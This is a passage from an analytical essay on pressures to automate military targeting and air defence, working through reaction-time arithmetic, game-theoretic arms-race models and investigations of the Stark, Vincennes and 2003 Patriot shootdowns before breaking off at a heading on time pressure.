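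An experiment could measure this directly. Half the crews would start with their old tools and half with the software, then switch, so that practice did not favour either. In some runs the organisers would fix the number of targets, and in others they would ask for as many as possible. They would include wrong recommendations, such as a decoy launcher or a bus marked as a troop carrier. They would record how long the crew examined each recommendation, whether anyone opened the original images or messages, and whether the decision was right. They would also have to check what the software had filtered out.

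If the defenders are right, crews with the software should spend longer on each decision and catch more of the planted errors, without rejecting more good targets. If this happens only when the organisers fix the number of targets, the software makes better judgement possible, but crews still need a commander willing to limit the pace. If crews spend longer but catch no more errors, they might need better evidence or different training.

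## Why does hesitation create pressure to automate?

A commander can slow the pace of decisions only if the enemy allows it. In April 2021 Gen. Mike Murray, then head of the US Army command that prepares for future wars, told a conference on the law of war that he had always made life-and-death decisions around a map board, with a lawyer beside him. In a war of long-range missiles and drone swarms, he said, "you're not going to have 30 seconds" for that. Breaking Defense reported that neither he nor later speakers seemed to have an answer.

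Hesitation can be useful, as when an officer waits for a second radar to confirm a track, or useless, as when she can't make up her mind. Automation removes both kinds of delay. Armed forces want to remove them because some threats arrive too fast or in too great a number, communications fail, and rivals may already have automated. These reasons justify different amounts of automation.

### Threats that arrive too fast

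The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first see it is about

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. The 4.12 allows for the way the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile 5 metres above it, the square roots are about 4.5 and 2.2, which gives 28 kilometres. A missile at 300 metres a second covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one at 900 metres a second covers it in 31.

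The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to confirm the track, launch an interceptor and wait for it to reach the missile. The crew then has 72 seconds to decide with the slower missile and 11 with the faster one. If the crew also reserves 15 seconds for a second interceptor in case the first misses, it has 57 seconds to decide with the slower missile and none with the faster one.

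Navies and armies long ago accepted automatic fire against attacks that come too fast for a person to respond. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes a mode on US warships called Auto-Special, which shoots down incoming warheads by following prewritten rules. It also describes armoured vehicles that intercept a rocket-propelled grenade before the crew knows about it. A grenade fired from 200 metres away may arrive in little more than a second, so a human in the loop would be useless there.

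But a navy can also gain time by raising the radar. By the same formula, an aircraft carrying one at 3,000 metres could see the same missile about 235 kilometres away. That would give the ship 13 minutes against the slower missile and more than four against the faster one. A fleet can't always keep such an aircraft overhead, and an enemy will try to shoot it down. Still, if a navy has only 92 seconds, that is partly because of the sensors it chose.

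The 92 seconds also apply only to the decision to shoot down the missile. If the attack came from an airfield, the airfield will still be there in an hour, so officers can take that long to decide whether to bomb it.

### Too many targets at once

Murray's main example was a swarm of 100 drones. He asked whether a person could pick out which to engage first "and then make 100 individual engagement decisions". He spoke more strongly in an earlier interview for The National Interest's *Drone Swarms Could Be Too Fast to Handle. Is AI the Answer?*, saying of armed drones flying in coordination that "there is no human who will be able to keep up with that".

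Simple arithmetic supports him. If 100 drones appear 5 kilometres away and fly at 30 metres a second, they arrive in 167 seconds. One operator who approves each shot separately has 1.7 seconds per drone. Ten operators have 17 seconds per drone if no two work on the same one.

Instead of making 100 separate decisions, an officer could approve fire at every drone that comes from the east during the next three minutes. She would control when and where the shooting starts, but not each shot. Murray wondered whether a human in the loop was necessary when the target is a machine, though he still wanted a person involved in decisions to use lethal force against people. His doubt is reasonable as long as the target really is a machine, but software can mistake a crewed helicopter for a drone, and shells that miss can hit people when they land.

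He also argued that software could make soldiers more accurate. In the Cold War, he said, the Army considered tank gunners ready for battle if they recognised 80% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards, whereas experimental algorithms now reached about 98.8%. The two scores come from different tests, however, and in the Air Force's missile-recognition program a high score fell sharply with an unfamiliar sensor.

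According to Asia Times, Murray's scenario meant the rules on human control might need to be relaxed. AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority* quotes Murray making a more modest request. He said that elected lawmakers set the policy that binds the Army, and that "now is the time to have that debate".

A force can also overload itself. The Army chose the goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If officers reviewed only 100 targets an hour, they would strike fewer targets. But a ship's crew that reviewed only ten of 100 incoming drones might lose the ship.

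### Lost communications

A person can approve a weapon's shot only if a communication link connects them to the weapon. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) describe two advantages of doing without the link. The enemy has no link to jam or hijack, and the weapon doesn't have to wait while a signal travels to the operator and back. Altmann and Sauer want a ban on autonomous weapons, so they have no interest in exaggerating the advantage. It can be large in the air. If two aircraft close at 600 metres a second, a two-second delay brings them 1.2 kilometres nearer to each other before the drone responds.

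A force sometimes limits its own communications to avoid detection. The U.S. Army's *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* describes an imagined battle in which a soldier in a tank sees dozens of drones on his display but decides not to warn the battalion by radio, because the transmission would make his company easier to detect. Approving each shot from a distance would require a steady exchange of such transmissions.

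Jamming is a strong argument for automating the last seconds of a drone's attack, but it doesn't by itself justify letting the drone search for targets alone. Suppose an operator has chosen a vehicle and jamming cuts her video feed ten seconds before impact, a familiar problem for drone pilots in Ukraine. At 30 metres a second, software has to guide the drone for the last 300 metres to a target that a person has already seen. A drone that searches alone for an hour at that speed can fly 108 kilometres and attack vehicles that no person has looked at. Instead of allowing that search, the force could program the drone to return when its link fails.

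Operators also have ways to keep a link to their drones. Altmann and Sauer mention chains of short line-of-sight connections, which can carry commands without necessarily revealing the drone's location. Layton's proposal to keep a crewed ship or aircraft near the uncrewed ones would also help maintain a link.

### Fear that the opponent has already automated

Fear of a rival's automation requires only a belief about the rival, whereas engineers can measure a missile's speed, a swarm's size or a jammer's effect. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

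Robert Work later asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster, "even if they're bad". A fast force can tolerate bad decisions that harm bystanders its commanders don't care about, but not ones that lead it to shoot down its own aircraft.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) treats Work's question as a "security dilemma", a term he takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis used it for situations in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. If one state automates to react faster, its rival has less time and automates too. Both end up with less control and no lasting lead. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares this with poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed gas partly because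 it feared French work on it, and soldiers on both sides then suffered from a weapon that gave neither a significant advantage.

He does not think this amounts to an arms race in the traditional sense, in which military budgets grow by more than 10% a year. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's armed forces doubled their spending on AI to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023, and that it will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Those sums are still small beside whole defence budgets, but even cheap software can shorten the time a rival has to respond.

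Officials also speak of a race to adopt AI, which is different from a race to fire first. Lawfare quotes US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not quite do what people intend. Hurried adoption can weaken oversight even if officers take their time over each target, because testers have less time to find out when the software fails.

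### When is a check worth the time?

The following rule is an illustration, not one that any armed force is known to use. A human review pays when

p · q · W > d · L

Here p is the chance that the machine is wrong, q is the share of its errors that a review catches, and W is the harm done by a wrongful strike. Their product is the harm a review is expected to prevent. But the delay also adds a chance d of a loss of size L.

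The example below compares a missile flying towards a ship with a planned strike on a building that software has identified as an ammunition depot. The values are invented, and harm is measured in arbitrary units.

| | Planned strike | Incoming missile |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the machine is wrong | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| q, share of errors that review catches | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| W, cost of a wrongful strike | 100 | 100 |
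| d, added chance of loss from delay | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| L, that loss | 20 | 200 |
| Harm prevented by review (p·q·W) | 5 | 0.2 |
| Harm caused by delay (d·L) | 0.4 | 60 |

For the depot, the review prevents more than 12 times as much harm as it causes. An analyst has an hour to study the building and may notice children in the yard, while the enemy is unlikely to empty the depot in that time. For the missile, the delay causes 300 times as much harm as the review prevents, because a ten-second look at a radar track catches few errors and the ship may be lost in the meantime. Both columns use the same harm for a wrongful strike, so the difference does not come from giving less weight to mistakes at sea.

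A ship that was right to run in automatic mode during the fighting may need human review once the fighting stops, even if its hardware stays the same. Suppose the ship is in a busy strait in peacetime, where nine out of ten contacts that the software flags as missiles are harmless aircraft, so p rises to 0.9. The delay is dangerous only when the contact really is a missile, so d falls to about 0.03. The review now prevents 9 units of harm and the delay causes 6, which makes the check worthwhile even though it still catches only a tenth of the errors.

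W, the harm from a wrongful strike, can also extend far beyond the immediate deaths. With the wartime values for the missile, a review would be worthwhile only if W exceeded 30,000 units. An ordinary mistake would not cause that much harm, but one that started a war might.

In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) proposes a simpler procedure for allied forces. Operators could act at once on identifications in which the software has high confidence, review those with medium confidence, and gather more information on the rest. This would at least stop two allies from treating the same output differently. But confidence measures only p, and only if the software estimates it correctly. Under this procedure, operators would probably have acted at once on most of the errors made by the Air Force's overconfident missile-recognition program. Operators should also review a depot beside a school, even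 at a confidence level that would justify firing at once on a missile over open sea.

The rule leaves out good strikes that a reviewer wrongly stops, which would count against review. It also treats every harm as something that can be weighed against a gain, although the law of war forbids some attacks whatever they would achieve. The rule may be most useful for showing why it matters that counts of caught errors are missing, since a force would need them to estimate q.

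### A game between two rivals

The rule covers one decision by one force. To see how fear of a rival changes the choice, suppose two states each decide whether to have people review attacks or automate them. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is State A's.

| | State B reviews | State B automates |
|---|---|---|
| State A reviews | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State A automates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

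If B reviews, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by reviewing. If B automates, A gets 1 by automating and 0 by reviewing. Whatever B does, A does better by automating, and the same is true of B. So both automate and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had reviewed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a state gains by automating even when it is certain its rival will review.

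Suppose accidents cut the gain from automating alone from 4 to 2. If B reviews, A gets 3 by reviewing and only 2 by automating, so A prefers to review. If B automates, A still prefers to automate. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to do what the other does. Mutual review is stable once the two sides trust each other, and otherwise mutual automation is.

We can calculate how much trust they need. Let t be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will review. Reviewing gives A an average of 3t, and automating gives 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t, so reviewing is better when t is more than one half. If A made itself less vulnerable, so that reviewing while B automates gave it 0.5 instead of 0, reviewing would be better when t was more than one third. Better radar cover, decoys or spare ships could therefore make restraint easier without any agreement between the two states.

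Which game the states are in depends largely on how much deciding faster helps a force win and how much its accidents harm the force itself. Altmann and Sauer point out that automated weapons could kill their own side's troops too quickly for anyone to intervene, which gives even a ruthless commander a reason to keep people involved. Accidents that kill only foreign civilians may not reduce the payoff from 4 to 2 unless the government cares about those deaths, or allies and courts punish it for them.

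*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives a reason to expect the stag hunt, at least for the most dangerous weapons. Militaries want systems that work, and a system with large safety flaws doesn't. Scharre doubts this because armed forces, he says, regard many accidental deaths as an unavoidable part of their work. Accidents accounted for nearly 32% of American service members' deaths from 2006 to 2020. During development of the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft, managers under schedule pressure ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people, but the Pentagon kept the programme. A military that accepts such losses for an aircraft may also accept them for an autonomous weapon it thinks it needs.

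States also act on the payoffs they expect, which may be wrong. Horowitz describes an early period of hype, when people think a technology works better than it does. A government may then expect a payoff of 4 from automating alone when the true payoff is 2. It would automate as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, and its rival might copy it before either learned about the accidents. Realistic tests could prevent this, but only if both governments believed the results.

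Trust is difficult because a weapon that needs human approval can look identical to one that doesn't. Altmann and Sauer say the difference may be one checkbox in the software, which a state could change back minutes after an inspection. They suggest putting a secure recorder in each weapon to log what passes between it and its operators, so that investigators could check the logs after a suspicious attack. That might deter cheating, but it would not reassure a general who needs to know immediately whether a rival has turned off human approval.

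The game also simplifies by treating automation as all or nothing. A state can let ships shoot down missiles automatically and still require a person to approve attacks on people, which is roughly the distinction Murray made. Two rivals could automate missile defence without either being tempted to automate bombing.

### Can speed itself start a war?

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who commented on Scout AI's demonstration, wrote an early study of this problem, *When Speed Kills*, in 2019. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk in which he examined how autonomous weapons speed up operations and reduce human control. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his point that fighting at machine speed can lead a country to win or lose sooner. Both prospects could weaken deterrence, because leaders have less reason to fear starting a war if they expect to win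 quickly, and a reason to strike first if they expect to lose quickly.

Horowitz's 2026 article applies this to nuclear weapons. A government may fear losing a conventional war so fast that it has no time for a reasoned decision about its nuclear forces. It might then prepare to launch on warning, before an incoming attack has landed, or authorize local commanders in advance to fire. This danger can arise before any AI makes a mistake, because the fear of a fast defeat is enough to change the government's plans.

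He also makes the opposite case. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, and leaders like to keep control of escalation. Tired and angry people make fatal mistakes too. Software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, much as a higher radar gives a ship's crew more time. Horowitz expects the outcome to depend mainly on whether a state is confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. A confident state has less reason to take risks with AI, which fits the finding that a less vulnerable player needs less trust. He admits there is hardly any evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems.

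Altmann and Sauer are more pessimistic. They imagine two swarms close to each other during a political crisis, each with software that must respond to an attack in a split second. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and counter-attacks, and the other side's software responds. Neither side could have tested this exchange beforehand, because neither has its enemy's software.

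Their evidence comes from markets. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped send American share prices plunging, and automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Scharre uses the same example, and told the 80,000 Hours podcast that war has no good equivalent of a circuit breaker. A regulator can stop everyone on a stock exchange at once, whereas two warring states would have to agree to stop.

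The comparison accurately describes feedback between programs, but it makes physical war look faster than it is. A trade takes milliseconds because only data has to move. Even at 900 metres a second, a missile takes half a minute to reach the ship in the example above, and a drone flying at 30 metres a second takes almost three minutes to cover 5 kilometres. A "flash war" is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, or where opposing armed machines are already close to each other. A country could reduce the risk by keeping its swarms further from the border.

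Other writers think the danger comes from replacing soldiers as well as from speed. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that leaders risk less politically by starting a war when machines do the fighting, so small conflicts between equal powers become more likely and some may grow. The Forge, an Australian military journal, reports the opposite view, that such weapons do not encourage escalation because they put fewer soldiers at risk. Both could be right at different stages. A government may send a drone somewhere it would never send a pilot, but losing the drone gives it less reason to retaliate than a pilot's death would.

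### What haste can cost

The pressure to automate rests on the idea that delay is harmful. It often is, but acting too soon also does harm, even to a force that cares only about winning.

Attacking quickly can give up the advantage of surprise. If a drone finds one of six hidden launchers, destroying it at once warns the other five crews to move, while watching it for an hour might reveal all six. A fast machine can wait if its programmers have thought of a reason for it to do so. In the U.S. Army's imagined tank battle, the automatic weapon station detects the drones but does not fire, because friendly positions are in the way. It keeps scanning beyond them in case the drones are a feint.

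A force can also act too quickly for its allies to keep up. Kreps describes two allied teams that receive the same surveillance data. One fires as soon as the software recommends it, and the other waits for a human review. This delays the strike, leaves two sets of sensors watching the same place, and wastes aircraft fuel. Acting first doesn't help the faster team if its attack depends on the slower one.

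A short delay can prevent many wrong strikes. If one sensor misidentifies a bus as a launcher 10% of the time, and a second makes the same error equally often but independently, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. Waiting 30 seconds for the second sensor to confirm the target would therefore cut these errors by 90%. The reduction is smaller if both sensors make the error because of the same camouflage or the same training data.

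Haste is most dangerous when a mistake could start a war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, knew that the system was new and thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He called the ground radar operators, who had detected nothing, and he reported a malfunction. By Scharre's account, Petrov had put the chance of a real attack at about 50%. He was right to hesitate, because the alarm was false. A system that passed it straight on would have saved a few minutes to no benefit.

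Scharre doubts that software would have stepped outside the situation as Petrov did. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that today's language models might well notice that a five-missile attack is strange. They might, but Horowitz points out that developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks, so nobody can check this against real cases. Scharre's stronger argument is that a government in a crisis can tell its officers to defend themselves but not start a war, and expect them to work out what that means as events unfold. He is not sure that AI would understand the consequences in the same way.

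Many military decisions have no such deadline. Air Force planners usually have three days or more for a fixed target, and a ten-minute human review takes up less than 0.3% of that time. Even when a ship's defences respond to a missile within seconds, its government can take a day to decide whether to fire one back. Diplomats may need hours just to find out whether an attack was deliberate, and Mishra and colleagues warn that too much AI in decisions could leave less room for diplomacy to settle a crisis.

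## What happened when weapons were already set to react automatically?

For decades, navies and armies have used weapons that can fire without waiting for a person, because an incoming missile may leave a crew 90 seconds or less to respond. The crew decides in advance what counts as a target and where the weapon may fire, and the machine applies those settings when something appears. Investigators have closely studied several accidents with such weapons. In some of them, the automatic mode was off or blocked, and people made the fatal mistakes.

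### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles, a six-barrelled gun with its own radar. In automatic mode it searches for fast objects heading for the ship, tracks them and fires, then follows its own shells on radar and corrects its aim. In manual mode it tracks a target and alerts the crew, but someone must order it to fire. In stand-by it has power but doesn't defend the ship. A "hold fire" setting stops the gun from shooting even in automatic mode. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, records that the one working Phalanx on the cruiser *Vincennes* was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

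Aegis connects a warship's main radar, computers, screens and missiles, and can follow many aircraft at once. Officers can enter rules based on a contact's speed, height, distance and course. Depending on the mode, the system then recommends, prepares or carries out an engagement. Aegis can't tell an airliner from a fighter by the radar echo. Adm. William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that identifying the type of aircraft was still "a matter for human judgment".

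Patriot protects bases and troops on land. Its software classifies each radar track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It uses the track's speed, height and path, and checks whether the object answers an electronic identification query. A crew can allow automatic fire at missiles while keeping fire at aircraft under manual control. If the software then misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, Patriot can fire at it without the crew deciding to.

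### The *Stark*: a gun in stand-by

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the American frigate *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf, outside both countries' declared war zones. An Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. Rear Adm. Grant Sharp led the investigation, and a copy of his report supplied by the US Navy (2018) reconstructs the attack minute by minute.

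The captain had known for almost an hour that an Iraqi aircraft was flying south, and had told the officer in charge of the ship's combat information centre to watch it closely. The ship's radar operators were following it eight minutes before the first hit. At about 9:03 p.m., when it was 43 nautical miles away, one of them asked to send a standard radio warning. The officer told him, "No, wait". At 9:05 the aircraft turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. The officer saw the change of course at about 9:07, around the time the pilot fired the first missile. The crew sent two radio warnings at 9:08. The first missile hit at 9:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

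The radar showed an aircraft closing on an almost constant bearing, a sign of a collision course. The crew expected it to fly past, and had organised themselves to collect data for a routine report. They also judged that its radar was searching rather than aiming a missile, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

Phalanx was in stand-by throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet about 19 minutes before the first hit, and nobody had taken his place. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says nobody passed this on to the officer directing the ship's defence. The captain later said he had kept the gun in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Sharp's finding that Phalanx was in stand-by is more reliable, because his team examined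 the equipment's status and questioned the crew under formal procedures.

Switching Phalanx to automatic might not have saved the ship. The gun had intermittently failed one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it since March. It also stood near the stern, while the missiles came from ahead and to the left, so the ship itself blocked the gun's line of fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the ship did not turn to a position from which the gun could fire.

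The rules of engagement did not hold the crew back either. They made a captain responsible for protecting the ship and said that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system could have prevented the first hit if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The case supports the worry about hesitation, since an earlier warning might have drawn a response or at least alerted the crew. But the crew lost most of the time because they didn't notice the danger, rather than because they were deciding whether to shoot. If they had seen the turn at 9:05, they would have had about four minutes before the first hit.

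The captain and the officer in the combat centre were reprimanded and left the Navy. The United States revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders in the Gulf did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In September 1987 it also reissued a notice that aircraft in the region should be ready to identify themselves to US warships.

### The *Vincennes*: a climbing airliner

Less than 14 months later, on 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. The flight left 27 minutes late. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the desks. Seven minutes after radar first detected the airliner, two missiles from the *Vincennes* hit it, killing about 290 people.

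Capt. Rogers, the ship's commander, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. His crew made two errors that persuaded him an Iranian F-14 fighter was attacking.

The first was about the aircraft's identity. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, and Flight 655 sent a civilian code throughout. The sailor responsible for identification selected the flight on his console as it left the airport. But the device that read the codes stayed set to the airport's distance, because an operator had to change that setting by hand as the aircraft approached. The device briefly displayed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced an F-14, and another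 crew member put that label on the large screen.

The second error was about height. The ship's recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, but in the last minute or so a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending. The investigators could not fully explain this. He may have called out distances that others took for heights. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts what he sees to fit it. The senior air-defence officer had the correct height on a console in front of him but didn't check it, and passed the false report to Rogers. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show height in real time.

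The evidence therefore doesn't support blaming only the people. The console showed the correct height, but the code reader had a design flaw that let a sailor select one aircraft and read the code of another.

An officer on the *Vincennes* called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles away, the captain judged that the aircraft was no threat. His crew had an easier task, because they weren't fighting gunboats and the airliner wasn't flying towards them.

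Rogers had told his superior that he would engage the aircraft at 20 nautical miles, but he held fire until it was about 10 away. At its speed of about 380 knots, that gave the crew of the *Vincennes* roughly another minute and a half. They sent more warnings in that time, and false reports that the aircraft was descending began. A glance at the right console would have shown its true altitude. The delay didn't help because nobody with influence over the decision used it to check the evidence.

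The airliner's failure to answer the warnings was also poor evidence of hostility. Some warnings went out on a military frequency, and others on a civilian emergency frequency that the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor. The *Vincennes*'s warnings, as Fogarty quotes them, left out the code his transponder was sending, so he could not easily have told that they were meant for him. The *Sides* sent a last warning shortly before Rogers fired, and that one apparently did include the code.

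Whether an automatic system would have spared the airliner depends on its rules. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's combat system. Crowe doubted that the altitude would have settled the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. A rule to shoot at any unidentified aircraft that comes close and ignores warnings would have destroyed Flight 655 even with accurate data. Exempting climbing aircraft would have saved it, but an attacker could exploit the exemption.

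Fogarty listed the *Stark* among the things on the captain's mind but did not measure how much it mattered. A navy that had just lost 37 sailors by waiting could easily have found it harder to wait again, and trying to avoid that error can make firing too soon more likely.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider displaying altitude on the large screens and making the code reader follow the selected aircraft. He also asked for studies of stress and for exercises that mixed simulated airliners with attackers. He wanted warnings to include the aircraft's transponder code, but the regional command rejected this and called its own revised wording adequate. Fogarty recommended no punishment, but the regional commander, Gen. George Crist, censured the air-defence officer. The defence secretary ordered Crist to withdraw the censure.

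The recordings may have been the most useful safeguard, though they came too late to save the passengers. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Fogarty's findings contradicted all three statements. One supervisor remembered seeing a height of 7,800 feet, but the tapes showed that the airliner was falling through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit.

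### Patriot: a jet classified as a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries had to stop Iraqi missiles while thousands of friendly aircraft flew overhead. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of the jet's path and speed as it descended towards the battery. The criteria were broad, covering missiles found around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado did not answer the identification query, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had no link to a headquarters with a wider view of the air traffic because their communications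 equipment had not yet arrived.

The crew had about a minute to react. They saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and fired. Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Unlike on the *Vincennes*, waiting would have helped even if nobody had checked anything.

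In the second case, the crew's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. By Scharre's account, the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible shot, apparently thinking he could still decide whether to fire. But readiness was the last condition necessary for the system to fire, and it did. A supervisor can't control a machine without knowing what it will do in its current mode, and the towboat accident in California 22 years later involved similar confusion.

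In a report released in 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in the first month in Iraq, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a very low error rate is dangerous. Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but 18% of the system's 11 engagements.

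The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the crews after the war, criticised training that relied on rote drills and left them with unwarranted trust in the machine, a problem researchers also study in laboratories as automation bias. More control alone would not have been enough, because the crew that shot down the Tornado already had to decide whether to fire and had little reason to think the symbol was wrong.

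Trust in the system was only part of the reason the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado. The crew also had no radio link and received no reply from the aircraft, and the system used a poor definition of a missile. With only a symbol on the screen and a minute to act, a sceptical crew might have fired too.

### Fixed rules and learned systems

More time did not reliably lead to better decisions in these accidents. The *Stark*'s crew had eight minutes of radar tracking and did too little, while the *Vincennes*'s captain had less than four minutes and the battery in the Tornado case had about one, and both fired at friendly or neutral aircraft. A person approved the shot in both cases, so having a human in the loop did not guarantee a correct decision. The accidents can't show how often automatic defence works, because investigators seldom write long reports when a crew shoots down a missile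 as planned. An assessment should also count Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles.

The older systems are an incomplete guide to newer AI. Their designers wrote fixed rules for a narrow class of targets, mainly fast objects approaching a ship or base. After the Tornado's loss, engineers could see that the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad and tighten them. A program that learns from examples may contain no written rule to correct. The developers of the Air Force's overconfident missile-recognition program could retrain it with more images, but they could not list every change in angle, weather or camouflage that might make it fail again.

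Fixed rules can also surprise their designers, as the false missile track over Iraq did, so the difference is one of degree. A learned system might have an advantage in a case like Flight 655 because it could weigh the climb, the civilian code, the air corridor and the late departure together, whereas the *Vincennes*'s crew had to combine them in their heads during a gunfight. Developers would have many recordings of airliners to train it on but very few of aircraft attacking warships, so they would have to simulate most of the attacks, as they would for nuclear warning software.

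## Can people judge well at the speed these systems allow?

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to make one decision. The US Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven would give one person 3.6 seconds per decision. Twenty people sharing the work equally without breaks would each have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if they worked in pairs and both had to agree.

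Passport officers work at a similar pace to those 20 people. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) gives their reported targets as 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. It adds that people with no time limit usually take five or six seconds to decide whether two photographs show the same person. So 3.6 seconds is too short even to compare two faces, and a military officer judging a target may need to look at several images, a map and the list of protected sites.

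Planning tools create the same problem. In DASH 2, a single company's tool produced more than 6,000 options in an hour. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 50 hours to check them, and a team of 20 would need two and a half hours. Nobody will check them all in a battle, so people will sample the options, let software filter them, or approve them unread.

Sampling measures a tool's reliability but leaves most of its errors in place. If 5% of the 6,000 options are faulty, an officer who checks 60 at random in half an hour will find about three faulty ones and leave about 297 on the list.

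Filtering is more practical. The 6,000 options covered about 20 problems, so an officer who reads only the top three for each also has 60 to check. She still makes the decision, but the software selects which options she considers. If the top three for one problem all rest on the same wrong guess about an enemy radar, she never sees the fourth option, which doesn't depend on that guess. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system", though it says this could free people for larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful.

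### Two opposite mistakes

Approving options without reading them is an extreme case of automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst never opens the images that software discarded.

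People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines good use of advice as telling right advice from wrong and following only the right advice. By that definition, an officer who approves 95% of recommendations is doing well only if the other 5% were the wrong ones.

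It can be hard to tell which mistake a crew has made. Kahn and colleagues present the *Vincennes* shootdown as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Fogarty's investigation only partly supports this, because Aegis did not classify the aircraft as an airliner and the crew mostly overlooked the system's correct data rather than rejecting it.

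### Time pressure, workload and a good record

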